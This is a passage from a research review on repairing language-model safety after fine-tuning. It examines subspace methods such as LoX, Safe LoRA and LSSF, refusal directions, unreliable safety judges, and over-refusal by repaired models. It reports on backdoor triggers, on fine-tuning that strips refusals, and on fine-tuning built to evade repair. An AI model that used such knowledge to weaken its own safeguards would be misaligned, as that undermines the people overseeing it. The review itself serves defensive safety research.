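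To connect the loss of refusals to the subspace, Perin and colleagues measured what share of the total weight change since the base model lay in the leading alignment directions. Writing F for the weight change from fine-tuning, they compared

‖UₖUₖᵀD‖ / ‖D‖ with ‖UₖUₖᵀ(D + F)‖ / ‖D + F‖

The share always fell after fine-tuning, and it tended to fall more in models that lost more safety. But the share can fall even when nothing inside the subspace changes. Suppose D has length 1 and lies entirely inside the subspace. If fine-tuning adds a change of length 1 orthogonal to it, the share drops from 1 to 0.71, although the part of D inside the subspace is unchanged. A falling share may therefore only reflect how much fine-tuning changed the weights, and we would expect larger changes to damage safety more anyway.

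Perin and colleagues also plotted how often attacks succeeded as the model's weights varied. The aligned model sat in a narrow safe region, and LoX moved it to a wider one, further from the unsafe weights. Fine-tuning then pushed it in much the same direction without making it unsafe. This suggests that LoX works by adding distance from the unsafe weights, and that the safety directions need not stay fixed during training.

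The choice of directions seems to matter. Amplifying all of D made the model write nonsense sooner than amplifying only the leading directions, and the best safety results always came from a low-rank version. This doesn't establish that the leading directions concern only safety. Amplifying a similar number of lower-ranked directions would be a useful comparison.

### Bypassing a protected subspace

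Fine-tuning can defeat protection in several ways, and only some of them involve a new pathway:

- The unfrozen weights can cancel the contribution of the frozen ones, as in the two-weight example.
- The outputs can change in unprotected directions that later layers also use. This may be what happened with SaLoRA.
- The safety directions can remain while the model stops acting on them, which is how Hossain and colleagues interpret WildGuard's failure.
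- A prompt can reach the model through inputs that the calibration set didn't cover. GuardSpace gives no exact guarantee for such prompts, and jailbreaks are an obvious candidate because people design them to look unlike plain harmful requests.

A new pathway would be a part of the model that had little influence on the answer to a harmful request before fine-tuning but produces compliance afterwards. To find one, researchers could copy activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one component at a time, and see which copies restore the refusal. Wei and colleagues didn't do this, so their alternative pathways remain a hypothesis.

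GuardSpace's results suggest that a model can be protected while it learns a harmless task. The model learned its task about as well as with ordinary LoRA, even though the projection blocked most changes that harmful prompts would trigger. But the method depends on controlling the training, because a user with the weights can remove the projection. LoX is the only method here designed for that situation.

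### What tracking can't establish

Drift and lost refusals occur together in Du and colleagues' models, but large weight changes could cause both without one causing the other. Their penalty gives stronger evidence that drift causes the lost refusals because it intervenes in training, but it affects every layer and every response token, so it might have preserved refusals in some way other than by reducing drift.

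Two experiments would test more directly whether the original refusal direction still works in a fine-tuned model. One is to ablate the direction and see whether the model's remaining refusals disappear. The other is to add it and see whether lost refusals return. The repair trials with SafetyLock and SPECTRA come close to the second test, since both restored some refusals with directions from the aligned model. Later layers in those fine-tuned models evidently still responded to the old directions. For realignment, this is better evidence than a high cosine similarity that the directions survived, and a moderate rotation need not rule out a repair.

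Researchers could test whether the rotation of the safety direction itself weakens refusals by applying that rotation to the aligned model. They would rotate the model's activations by the angle measured after fine-tuning, leave the weights unchanged, and count the refusals. As a control, they would rotate the activations by the same angle in a random plane. If only the first rotation made the model comply with harmful requests, drift would be a cause of the weakened refusals and not just a sign of them.

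## Controlled tests of whether the subspace is specific to safety

A subspace is specific to safety only if changing a model along it alters refusals and little else. Ponkshe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran the most direct tests of this and found no such subspace. They concluded that safe behaviour is entangled with the directions a model uses for learning in general. Three of their four experiments examine weight changes, and only one examines activations, where LSSF finds its subspace.

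### Models, measures and controls

The experiments used the public base and aligned versions of five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues applied SVD to the alignment change D, the same difference between aligned and base weights that Safe LoRA and LoX use. They built the projection P = UₖUₖᵀ from its k leading output directions, then trained all the weights of each aligned model on three kinds of data:

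- useful: 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA
- harmful: 4,000 unsafe questions and answers from BeaverTails
- mixed: mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples

Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, measures utility. For harmfulness, GPT-4o-mini scored answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

There are two random controls. One picks k singular vectors of D at random instead of taking the leading ones. The other takes the leading singular vectors of a random matrix of the same shape as D.

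If F is the weight change from fine-tuning, the energy-kept ratio is

‖PF‖² / ‖F‖²

Zhou and colleagues could have reported this share for LSSF's safety vector. The alignment subspace kept about as much as the random subspaces at every rank, after both useful and harmful training, so neither kind of fine-tuning was concentrated in the leading alignment directions. Projections of equal rank therefore leave corrections of equal size, which makes the comparison with random subspaces fair.

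To compare two matrices, they take from each the fewest leading directions that reach a chosen share η of its energy, and put them in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. The mode subspace overlap is

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / (the smaller of k₁ and k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The formula is the same as Wei and colleagues' φ, but here the energy share determines how many directions each side has. The sum in the numerator has k₁k₂ squared cosines, each averaging 1/d for random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, so the overlap expected by chance is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by d.

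### Keeping only the part inside the alignment subspace

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues added only PF to the aligned weights. Projecting onto the leading alignment directions generally preserved more of the mathematics gain than random projections did, and it also preserved more of the harmfulness from training on BeaverTails. They conclude that these directions amplify helpful and harmful behaviour "equally" and reflect how sensitive the model is to change rather than reflecting safety.

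Their tables allow a check of that word. The share of the fine-tuning effect that a projection recovers is

(projected score − aligned score) / (fine-tuned score − aligned score)

For Llama 2, harmfulness was 1.74 before fine-tuning, 3.41 after fine-tuning, and 2.61 when the projection kept the leading half of the directions. The projection therefore retained 0.87 of the 1.67 increase, or 52%. The table gives the same calculation for every model at half rank. In the random columns, the first figure is for random singular vectors of D and the second is for a random matrix.

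| Model | Accuracy: leading half | Accuracy: random half | Harmfulness: leading half | Harmfulness: random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43%, 43% | 69% | 43%, 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27%, 27% | 49% | 22%, 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0%, 14% | 44% | 28%, 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43%, 39% | 56% | 45%, 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50%, 50% | 52% | 21%, 25% |

The leading half beat both random halves in every model on both measures, so these directions matter for more than safety. But the word "equally" fits only two of the models. Compared with the average of the two controls, the leading half recovered 11 points more accuracy and 12 points more harmfulness in Llama 3.2 1B, and 21 and 19 points more in Qwen 7B. In the other three models, it recovered 9 to 14 points more accuracy but 25 to 30 points more harmfulness. The alignment directions there seem to have some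 particular connection with safety, though far from an exclusive one. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Ponkshe and colleagues write more cautiously that subspaces which amplify safe behaviours "also amplify useful ones".

The accuracy percentages are imprecise because GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two models' accuracies has a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points. At half rank, the leading and random directions differ by only 1 to 3 points. The leading directions do better in all five models, so they probably have some advantage, but its size is uncertain.

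Accuracy and harmfulness may also respond differently to the same amount of weight change. One way to account for this is to estimate how large a random subspace must be to match the leading half of the directions on each measure. Interpolating between the ranks in the tables gives about 75% of the directions for harmfulness and 58% for accuracy in Llama 2, and about 69% and 60% in Llama 3.2 1B. The estimates for the Qwen models range from 67% to 93% and are too noisy to rank. The evidence for a special connection with harmfulness is therefore weaker than it appears from the percentages, except perhaps in Llama 2.

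Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about small subspaces. Half the rank of Llama 2's matrices is about 2,000 directions, whereas repair methods are usually meant to work with far fewer. When the projection kept only the leading 1%, or about 40 directions, it recovered just 4% of the added harmfulness, which left hardly any effect to compare. Even a projection that kept 99% of the directions recovered only 65% to 84% of the harmfulness, depending on the model. Something besides the choice of directions must have reduced the effect, possibly rounding, since the models store their weights in 16 bits.

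### Removing that part

The second experiment is closer to a repair. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on the mixed data and removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace:

W(repaired) = W(aligned) + (I − P)F

If the harmful part of the update lay mostly along the leading alignment directions, removing them would reduce harmfulness faster than accuracy. According to the paper, the two fell at similar rates, and accuracy fell faster than it did with random directions. Projection therefore could not reduce the effect of the harmful examples without a similar loss of accuracy.

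Checks on two Qwen models gave evidence against general damage as the explanation. MMLU scores stayed within about a percentage point at every setting, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous stayed at 3% to 6%. In ten layers of Qwen 1.5B, projecting one layer at a time did not separate safety from learning either.

The numerical tables for this experiment are hard to use. Their scores rise with the share of directions, as they would if the projection kept those directions instead of removing them, and the captions describe a projection that keeps them. Some values also seem to be copying errors. For Llama 2, the harmfulness scores of the leading directions match those of the random matrix to two decimals at all five ranks. Up to half rank, the scores of both random controls also match those in the table for purely harmful training, although the fine-tuned models are different.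 These matches cast doubt on the 21% and 25% given above for Llama 2. The comparison with a random subspace of about 75% doesn't depend on the repeated values.

A more basic limitation is that D also reflects general instruction training, which the experiment doesn't separate from safety. To exclude general abilities as Wei and colleagues did, one could estimate a projection Pᵤ from the mathematics update and remove only

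(I − Pᵤ)PF

The paper doesn't appear to include such a test. If one showed that harmfulness fell while mathematical ability stayed intact, safety would be separable, but not by the leading directions of D alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety training. It estimates a general-capability subspace from gradients on small datasets for skills such as reasoning and coding, so that safety training can avoid it.

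Ponkshe and colleagues partly address the problem by repeating their tests on Llama models that they had trained specifically for safety. But the training had a limited effect. It lowered harmfulness from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama 2, while the public aligned versions score 2.80 and 1.74. Failing to find a safety subspace in these barely safe models is therefore weak evidence about safer ones.

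### Comparing the weight changes directly

The third experiment tests for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights, without assuming it lies in the leading directions of D. Alignment training and harmful training have opposite effects on safety. If both act on a common safety subspace, their updates should overlap more with each other than with the mathematics update.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that all pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates. No layer in any model had its largest overlap between the alignment and harmful updates. In the models trained specifically for safety, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

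This is a problem for methods that expect safety damage to occur along the alignment directions. It less clearly shows that mathematics and harm share a mechanism. Both fine-tuning runs start from the same aligned weights and use the same optimiser and settings, while the alignment update comes from a different and probably much longer training process. Two short runs on unrelated harmless tasks might overlap just as much. Without that comparison, the overlap could be mostly due to the common starting point.

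Updates can also come to overlap during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies fine-tuning that begins almost perpendicular to a safety-sensitive subspace. Under its assumptions, the weighted distance that the model moves inside that subspace is at least about

γt²/2 − εt

for a short time t. Here ε measures the small initial overlap and γ the effect of curvature, which turns the direction of training as the weights change. The bound becomes positive once t exceeds 2ε/γ. Useful training can therefore drift into directions that matter for safety even if its first step hardly touches them.

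Mode subspace overlap also ignores the sign of a direction. Zhang and colleagues report in their work on one-example repair that the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients. Opposite directions span the same line, so they would get the same overlap score as identical directions. Two updates can therefore have a high overlap and still differ in effect, though this doesn't explain the low overlap between alignment and harmful training.

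### Comparing activations

For the activation experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues used 5,000 prompts each from a competition mathematics dataset, BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and non-toxic statements. They recorded the last generated token's activation at every layer of the aligned model and of two fine-tuned versions, one trained on useful data and one on mixed data. They computed the overlap between datasets, averaging over layers from 65% to 90% of the model's depth.

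The activation subspaces for mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than random subspaces would, and in some cases more than the subspaces for the two harmful sets did. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence against a distinct safety subspace in activations. They got similar results when they used earlier response tokens and when they replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset.

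The overlap can be high even when a direction separates refusal from compliance. Suppose ten directions reach the energy threshold in each dataset and nine are common to both. If the remaining one differs completely, the overlap is still 0.9. The threshold may also exclude a direction with only 2% of the energy. The refusal direction in the earlier worked example held only 6%.

Even complete overlap is little evidence against linear separability, because a subspace doesn't determine where the prompts lie within it. For example, every activation could have a large, variable first coordinate, and a second coordinate between 1 and 3 for harmful prompts and between −3 and −1 for harmless ones. Both sets span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. The experiment therefore cannot support the paper's statement that safety alignment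 is "not linearly separable".

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that an analysis of high-energy directions can miss the refusal direction in real models. Nakamura subtracted the base model's activations from the aligned model's on 200 harmful requests, using the same chat template for both. The top singular vector of these differences had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of only 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.39 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.18 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Nakamura attributes this to an average shift that harmful and harmless prompts share. Subtracting the average shift on harmless questions raised the similarities to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50. Part of the improvement is built into the method, because the mean of the corrected data is the aligned model's refusal direction minus the corresponding difference in the base model. However, a suitable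 reference is meant to remove the shared shift, and Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure has no such reference.

Nakamura also compared ablations of three leading directions, before that correction, with ablations of three random ones:

| Model | Refusals before | Leading directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 0% | 99% |
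| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 54% | 95% |

Refusals clearly depend on the leading directions in Gemma and Qwen, though the random directions used for comparison probably carry much less of the models' activity than the leading ones do. Nakamura found that contrasts such as English against French also occupy about 1% or less of the available dimensions, so low dimension alone does not show that a subspace is specific to safety.

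### Harm, topic and refusal

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of aligned models and their base models. The classifiers ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 95% to 98% of the time for aligned models and 91% to 94% of the time for base models, compared with about 84% for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Most of the separation therefore exists before safety training, which fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that safety training mainly connects existing knowledge of harm to refusals.

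Safety directions can last through further training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), classifiers trained on a base model to detect harmful requests worked about as well on two models derived from it, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. This supports the idea that a correction can tolerate some rotation. But the classifiers also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

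*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested this weakness with 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. With a threshold chosen on ordinary test sets, the classifier for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. A direction that looks specific to safety when the comparison text is mathematics or cooking may respond mostly to dangerous subjects. A repair based on such a direction could make the model refuse legitimate questions about those subjects.

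The directions for harm and refusal can also be nearly perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Using mathematics prompts as the comparison does not distinguish the two directions.

### The reply on steering

Steering and ablation experiments seem to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, since a single direction can turn refusals on or off. In an appendix, they reply that both findings can be true. Steering shows local control, meaning refusals in a given model are very sensitive to some directions at some layers. They object to the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and remains valid after fine-tuning. They name Safe LoRA and SaLoRA as methods that rely on this claim.

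The claim that a safety subspace is unique and permanent needs its own evidence, but a repair method can work without such a subspace. It only needs directions that still affect the fine-tuned model's behavior and whose side effects are small enough to accept. The SafetyLock and SPECTRA trials give some evidence that directions can still have this effect after fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues' activation experiment doesn't test whether the subspace is stable under fine-tuning, because it compared different prompts within each model rather than the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

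### Which claims survive

Repair methods are based on the claim that the choice of directions matters, beyond making the fine-tuning update F smaller. Random subspaces are a weak control for this claim. Projecting F onto a random half of the dimensions gives F/2 on average, but each projection is about 0.71 times as long as F. The rest of each projection is random scatter, which contributes little in any consistent direction. Multiplying F by 0.71 gives a change of the same length without the scatter, and probably has a stronger effect.

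Lee and colleagues included this stricter control. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples with two LoRA configurations, then repaired it with a projection in the style of Safe LoRA. The projection left only 8% to 17% of the update's length. The ranges cover three training runs:

| Repair | Refusals, first configuration | Refusals, second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto alignment directions | 88–96% | 80–94% |
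| Shrinking the update to the same length | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Random subspace | 2–36% | 2–22% |

The random subspace left 42% to 46% of the length, so its poor result is not a fair comparison. The alignment directions did better in these runs than shrinking, which is a fair comparison, but shrinking did just as well when the fine-tuning was designed to evade repair. The harmful data taught no useful task, so the experiment did not test whether repair preserves one.

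Another claim is that a projection can undo safety damage without a matching loss of ability. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), a study of merging models with different skills, supports this claim in a favourable case. Its method removes the part of each model's weight change that lies in a safety subspace, which has rank 8 in the main case. When one of the merged models had had its refusals deliberately removed, the method restored safety to the original level in strongly aligned models without changing capability. In a weakly aligned Mistral model, it restored ordinary refusals but not resistance to adaptive attacks. The method is also limited when the damage lies outside the subspace. In a direct comparison, discarding whole layers instead worked equally well, so the exact directions may not have mattered.

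GuardSpace, the null-space method of Zhang and colleagues, improves safety without a proportional loss of utility. It doesn't use the alignment subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested, so the strict trade-off they found applies to filtering along the leading directions of D, not to every linear method.

The entanglement is probably uneven within a model too. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) restricts safety training to selected attention heads. Training the heads where safety and utility conflict most reduced Mistral's MMLU score to 27.78%, and removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised it to 51.43%. Training low-conflict heads with the same correction gave 53.46%. Ponkshe and colleagues searched layer by layer, so they could have missed differences between heads in the same layer.

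The most doubtful claim is that a model has one fixed safety region, which any reasonable sample of harmful requests will reveal. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) took published methods for finding safety-critical weights or neurons and ran each on ten datasets. They measured overlap as the number of components found with all ten datasets divided by the number found with at least one. For three scoring methods, including the two from Wei and colleagues' work on individual weights, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

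Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable region independent of the dataset. That is fair, but the remaining overlap is not negligible, since practically no weights would appear in all ten selections if each dataset selected 1% of them at random. The results are consistent with a common core plus a large part that depends on the prompts, though they concern weights, not activations. A corresponding test for LSSF would compute the subspace from several calibration sets, exclude the directions that ordinary answers use, and measure how much of the remaining subspace is the same across sets.

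## Checks on how restored safety is measured

Most repair trials report one safety score, usually from a single automatic judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined how reliable such scores are after fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained two Llama 3 models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion) on five datasets: Alpaca, school mathematics, science questions with worked answers, multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions (BoolQ). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, using rank 16 or 64 and adapting either two attention matrices per layer or all the linear matrices. They tested the models after each of five passes through the training data, using 1,840 harmful prompts from three public collections.

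The conclusion depended on when during fine-tuning the model was tested, because harmfulness tended to peak early while accuracy on the task kept rising. Users would therefore probably keep a late version, which is often safer than an early one. Qwen 4B, which gave harmful answers 27% of the time before fine-tuning, even became safer on average. A repair trial that starts from an early version may involve more damage than most users would encounter.

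### One-word answers

The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and to a BoolQ question, "True" or "False". Models trained on these tasks often answered the safety prompts in the same format. Given a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, one Llama 8B model replied "FALSE".

The main judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think this happened because such exchanges are unlike anything in Llama Guard's training data. They also measured coherence by perplexity under GPT-2 and found that less coherent Qwen 4B models tended to get higher harmfulness scores.

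Errors of this kind can make a repair look better than it is. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets 100 harmful requests. It declines 30, gives harmful answers to 20 and replies to the other 50 with a single letter. The judge marks 40 of those letters unsafe and counts the other 10 as refusals, so the measured refusal rate is 40%. If a repair turns all the letters into refusals, the rate doubles to 80%, even though the model still gives the same 20 harmful answers.

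### A second look at Safe LoRA

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA, which projects selected LoRA updates using the difference between aligned and base weights. For ordinary LoRA, they chose the most accurate of the 20 versions of each model. For Safe LoRA, they chose both the most accurate version and the least harmful one. The table uses the most accurate version for both methods, because using the least harmful version only for Safe LoRA would favour it. Each cell shows the share of harmful answers with ordinary LoRA and then with Safe LoRA, followed by the change in task accuracy in percentage points.

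| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| Mathematics | 11.2% → 7.2% (−3.1) | 6.9% → 3.2% (−0.7) | 8.5% → 6.9% (+6.3) | 7.0% → 5.9% (+4.8) |
| Science, worked answers | 10.8% → 8.3% (−8.0) | 3.6% → 6.7% (−4.1) | 14.2% → 8.3% (+1.5) | 5.7% → 9.7% (−1.8) |
| ARC | 10.7% → 4.8% (−1.0) | 6.5% → 5.2% (0.0) | 48.7% → 5.8% (−1.0) | 35.8% → 18.6% (+0.8) |
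| BoolQ | 17.1% → 17.1% (−0.8) | 7.8% → 10.0% (−0.1) | 5.2% → 5.2% (−0.1) | 7.1% → 8.2% (−0.4) |

Safe LoRA made ten of the 16 models safer, left two about the same and made four less safe. The largest improvement by far was 43 points for Qwen 4B on ARC, a task where one-word answers make the score least reliable. Safe LoRA also made answers more coherent on ARC and BoolQ, so part of the apparent gain in safety may only reflect that the models were writing ordinary sentences again.

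Choosing the least harmful version instead could greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama 8B on mathematics, it lowered harmful answers from 3.2% to 2.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 49.7%. The model scored 45.9% before fine-tuning, so the safest version kept very little of what the user wanted it to learn.

### Whether this affects LSSF

LSSF's trials share two of these features. Zhou and colleagues trained models for ten passes on sorting news and questions into categories, which requires only very short outputs, and used Llama Guard 3 as the only judge. They preferred it to GPT-4 for its lower rate of false alarms, but that advantage may not hold for one-word answers. Llama Guard might pass a reply such as "Business" as safe, which would hide damage, but the ARC results suggest it could also mark the reply unsafe, which would exaggerate the damage before repair.

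The effect is probably small, however. The training data also contained 500 harmful questions with full harmful answers, so the models had practice in answering such questions in sentences. In the medical dialogue trial, the model learns to write whole replies, but the unrepaired Llama's refusal rates were exactly the same as after both classification tasks, at 0.49 on HarmfulQA and 0.12 on CATQA. Such close agreement between full fine-tuning and LoRA is a little surprising. Qwen's rates were also similar across the three tasks. If one-word answers had caused most of the measured damage, the medical models should have looked much safer.

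The dialogues in the medical trial are in Chinese, and the judge might be less reliable if the model also answered in Chinese. Publishing a sample of the answers would show which language the model used and whether the judge scored them reliably.

### Four outcomes behind one rate

A refusal rate on harmful requests can combine or miss four different outcomes:

- The model appropriately declines a harmful request.
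- The model declines a harmless request. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect this.
- The model writes something incoherent. A keyword test counts this as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, and Llama Guard may label it either way.
- The model gives a safe but helpful answer. It might explain why tampering with food is dangerous and where to report it, without describing a method. A keyword test may again count a successful attack, while Llama Guard should label the answer safe.

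Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the SORRY-Bench judge, which classifies whether an answer complies with the request. For models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally more common than harmfulness, so Llama Guard did not flag some of the answers that complied. The two scores agreed better in larger models. In Llama 1B, harmfulness sometimes fell between the first and last passes while compliance rose.

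The choice of prompts also affected measured safety. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B was much safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on BeaverTails prompts chosen for clear harmful intent. LSSF's consistent results on three prompt collections are therefore more convincing than a result on one would be, although the same judge scored all three.

### Three repairs and three judges

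Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared SafetyLock and RESTA with their own method, which takes a direction v from the aligned model's activations in each layer and amplifies what the layer writes along it:

W′ = W + λvvᵀW

They tested eight publicly available models related to the aligned Llama 3.2 1B, including its base model. The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is better. The second column is the share of harmless requests the models accepted on tests designed to provoke false refusals.

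| | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 55.8 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| No repair | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Han and Takahashi's method | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

SafetyLock and RESTA look equally good on safety, but SafetyLock nearly halved the share of harmless requests that were accepted, while RESTA raised it slightly. SafetyLock was applied at a strength fixed in advance, so a weaker setting might have done better.

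These scores warrant considerable caution. Even the aligned model averaged only 16.9 for general ability, and that average includes a four-option test on which guessing would score 25. The judges are a more serious problem. Han and Takahashi had a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model each choose between two labels, and used the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 answers, whereas three fair coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. A majority vote improves on a single judge only if the judges are right more often than wrong, and agreement this low gives little reason to assume they are.

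Han and Takahashi's main result disappears with some choices of judge. Their method raised safety in the Llama models by 8.5 points according to the judges' majority verdict. The gain was 12.1 points with Qwen as the only judge, but −0.1 with either Llama or Gemma alone. These single-judge figures leave out two of the eight models. The researchers therefore treat the size of the gains as only a rough guide. Human labels on a sample could have shown which judge was right, but they did not collect any.

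### Over-refusal in other trials

The LSSF paper doesn't test for over-refusal, and its results give some reason to do so. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 87% of AdvBench requests in the JailJudge test, while the repaired models in the main trials refused 99% to 100%. If the two tests are comparable, LSSF made the models refuse more than the original aligned model did. This could be an improvement, but a general shift toward refusing would produce the same numbers.

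Zhang and colleagues did not run a dedicated test of over-refusal for one-example repair. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts but not its 250 safe ones, which are meant to measure over-refusal. Chhabra and colleagues found that SPECTRA caused few additional false refusals, but they measured this on ordinary instructions.

Han and Takahashi found a clearer downside in larger models. Their method raised safety by 1.3 points in models related to Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 4.4 points. In models related to Qwen 3.5 27B, safety rose by 5.6 points and acceptance fell by 7.6.

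The harmless prompts used to compute the direction also made a difference. Han and Takahashi had included harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which one might expect to make the direction more specific to harm. When they used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, the change in acceptance went from −4.8 to +1.2 points in one model and from −4.2 to +4.5 in another. With only two models and such unreliable judges, this is only weak evidence that over-refusal depends on the calibration set, but it is easy to check.

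### Attacks and further fine-tuning

Several repair trials include adversarial prompts. SafetyLock and SPECTRA, for example, reduced the success of some attacks on fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues trained models to comply when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. After repair with a single example, attack success with the trigger fell from 92.7% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 92.7% to 10.6% in Qwen. Zhou and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts only on an aligned model strengthened with LSSF's filter, not on a repaired fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi used a fixed set of jailbreaks, so their results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the repair.

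The repair trials do not seem to have included a second round of fine-tuning. This gap is important because companies often retrain a model when they get new data. There is little reason to expect a repaired model to be more durable than the original aligned model, which can lose its refusals after training on a few harmful examples. The closest evidence is for LoX, which strengthens an aligned model's safety before fine-tuning and gave mixed protection.

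One could repeat the repair after each round of fine-tuning, but a method that adds the same correction every time may overshoot. If the second round removes only half of the first correction, adding the full correction again leaves the model with 1.5 times the intended amount. Zhang and colleagues saw that too strong a correction can make a model refuse ordinary requests.

### Which models the trials cover

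LSSF's trials used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues showed that training on their one example converged within ten passes in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also repaired GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. None of these trials includes a current frontier model.

Reasoning models have had a little attention. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, running Qwen in its thinking mode. Their method applies SVD to the fine-tuning update and drops every singular value below a threshold, about 2.86 times the median for a square matrix. They report that it restored safety on three separate measures after harmless fine-tuning. Because the method uses no safety data, it would be a good baseline for any repair that depends on a safety subspace. They removed the model's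 reasoning before scoring its answers. If they did the same in the safety tests, harmful details in the reasoning would not affect the score.

### A minimum fair trial

A convincing trial of LSSF or a similar method would need at least the following:

1. **A random projection of equal rank.** For each weight matrix, researchers would replace the recorded directions with the same number of random ones and scale the correction to the same size.
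2. **Matched task accuracy.** They would adjust the strength of every method until the repaired models did equally well on the user's task, then compare safety. LSSF's classification tests had 1,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points at 64% accuracy, so smaller differences may be noise.
3. **Two judges and human checks.** One judge would look for refusal and the other for harmful content. People would read a random sample of the answers and an extra sample where the judges disagree, counting incoherent answers separately.
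4. **Over-refusal tests.** The prompts would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the comparison would include the original aligned model, since it may already refuse too much.
5. **Renewed fine-tuning.** Researchers would train the repaired model and the aligned model on the same new data, once with harmless examples and once with a few harmful ones, and repeat the safety tests after each pass.
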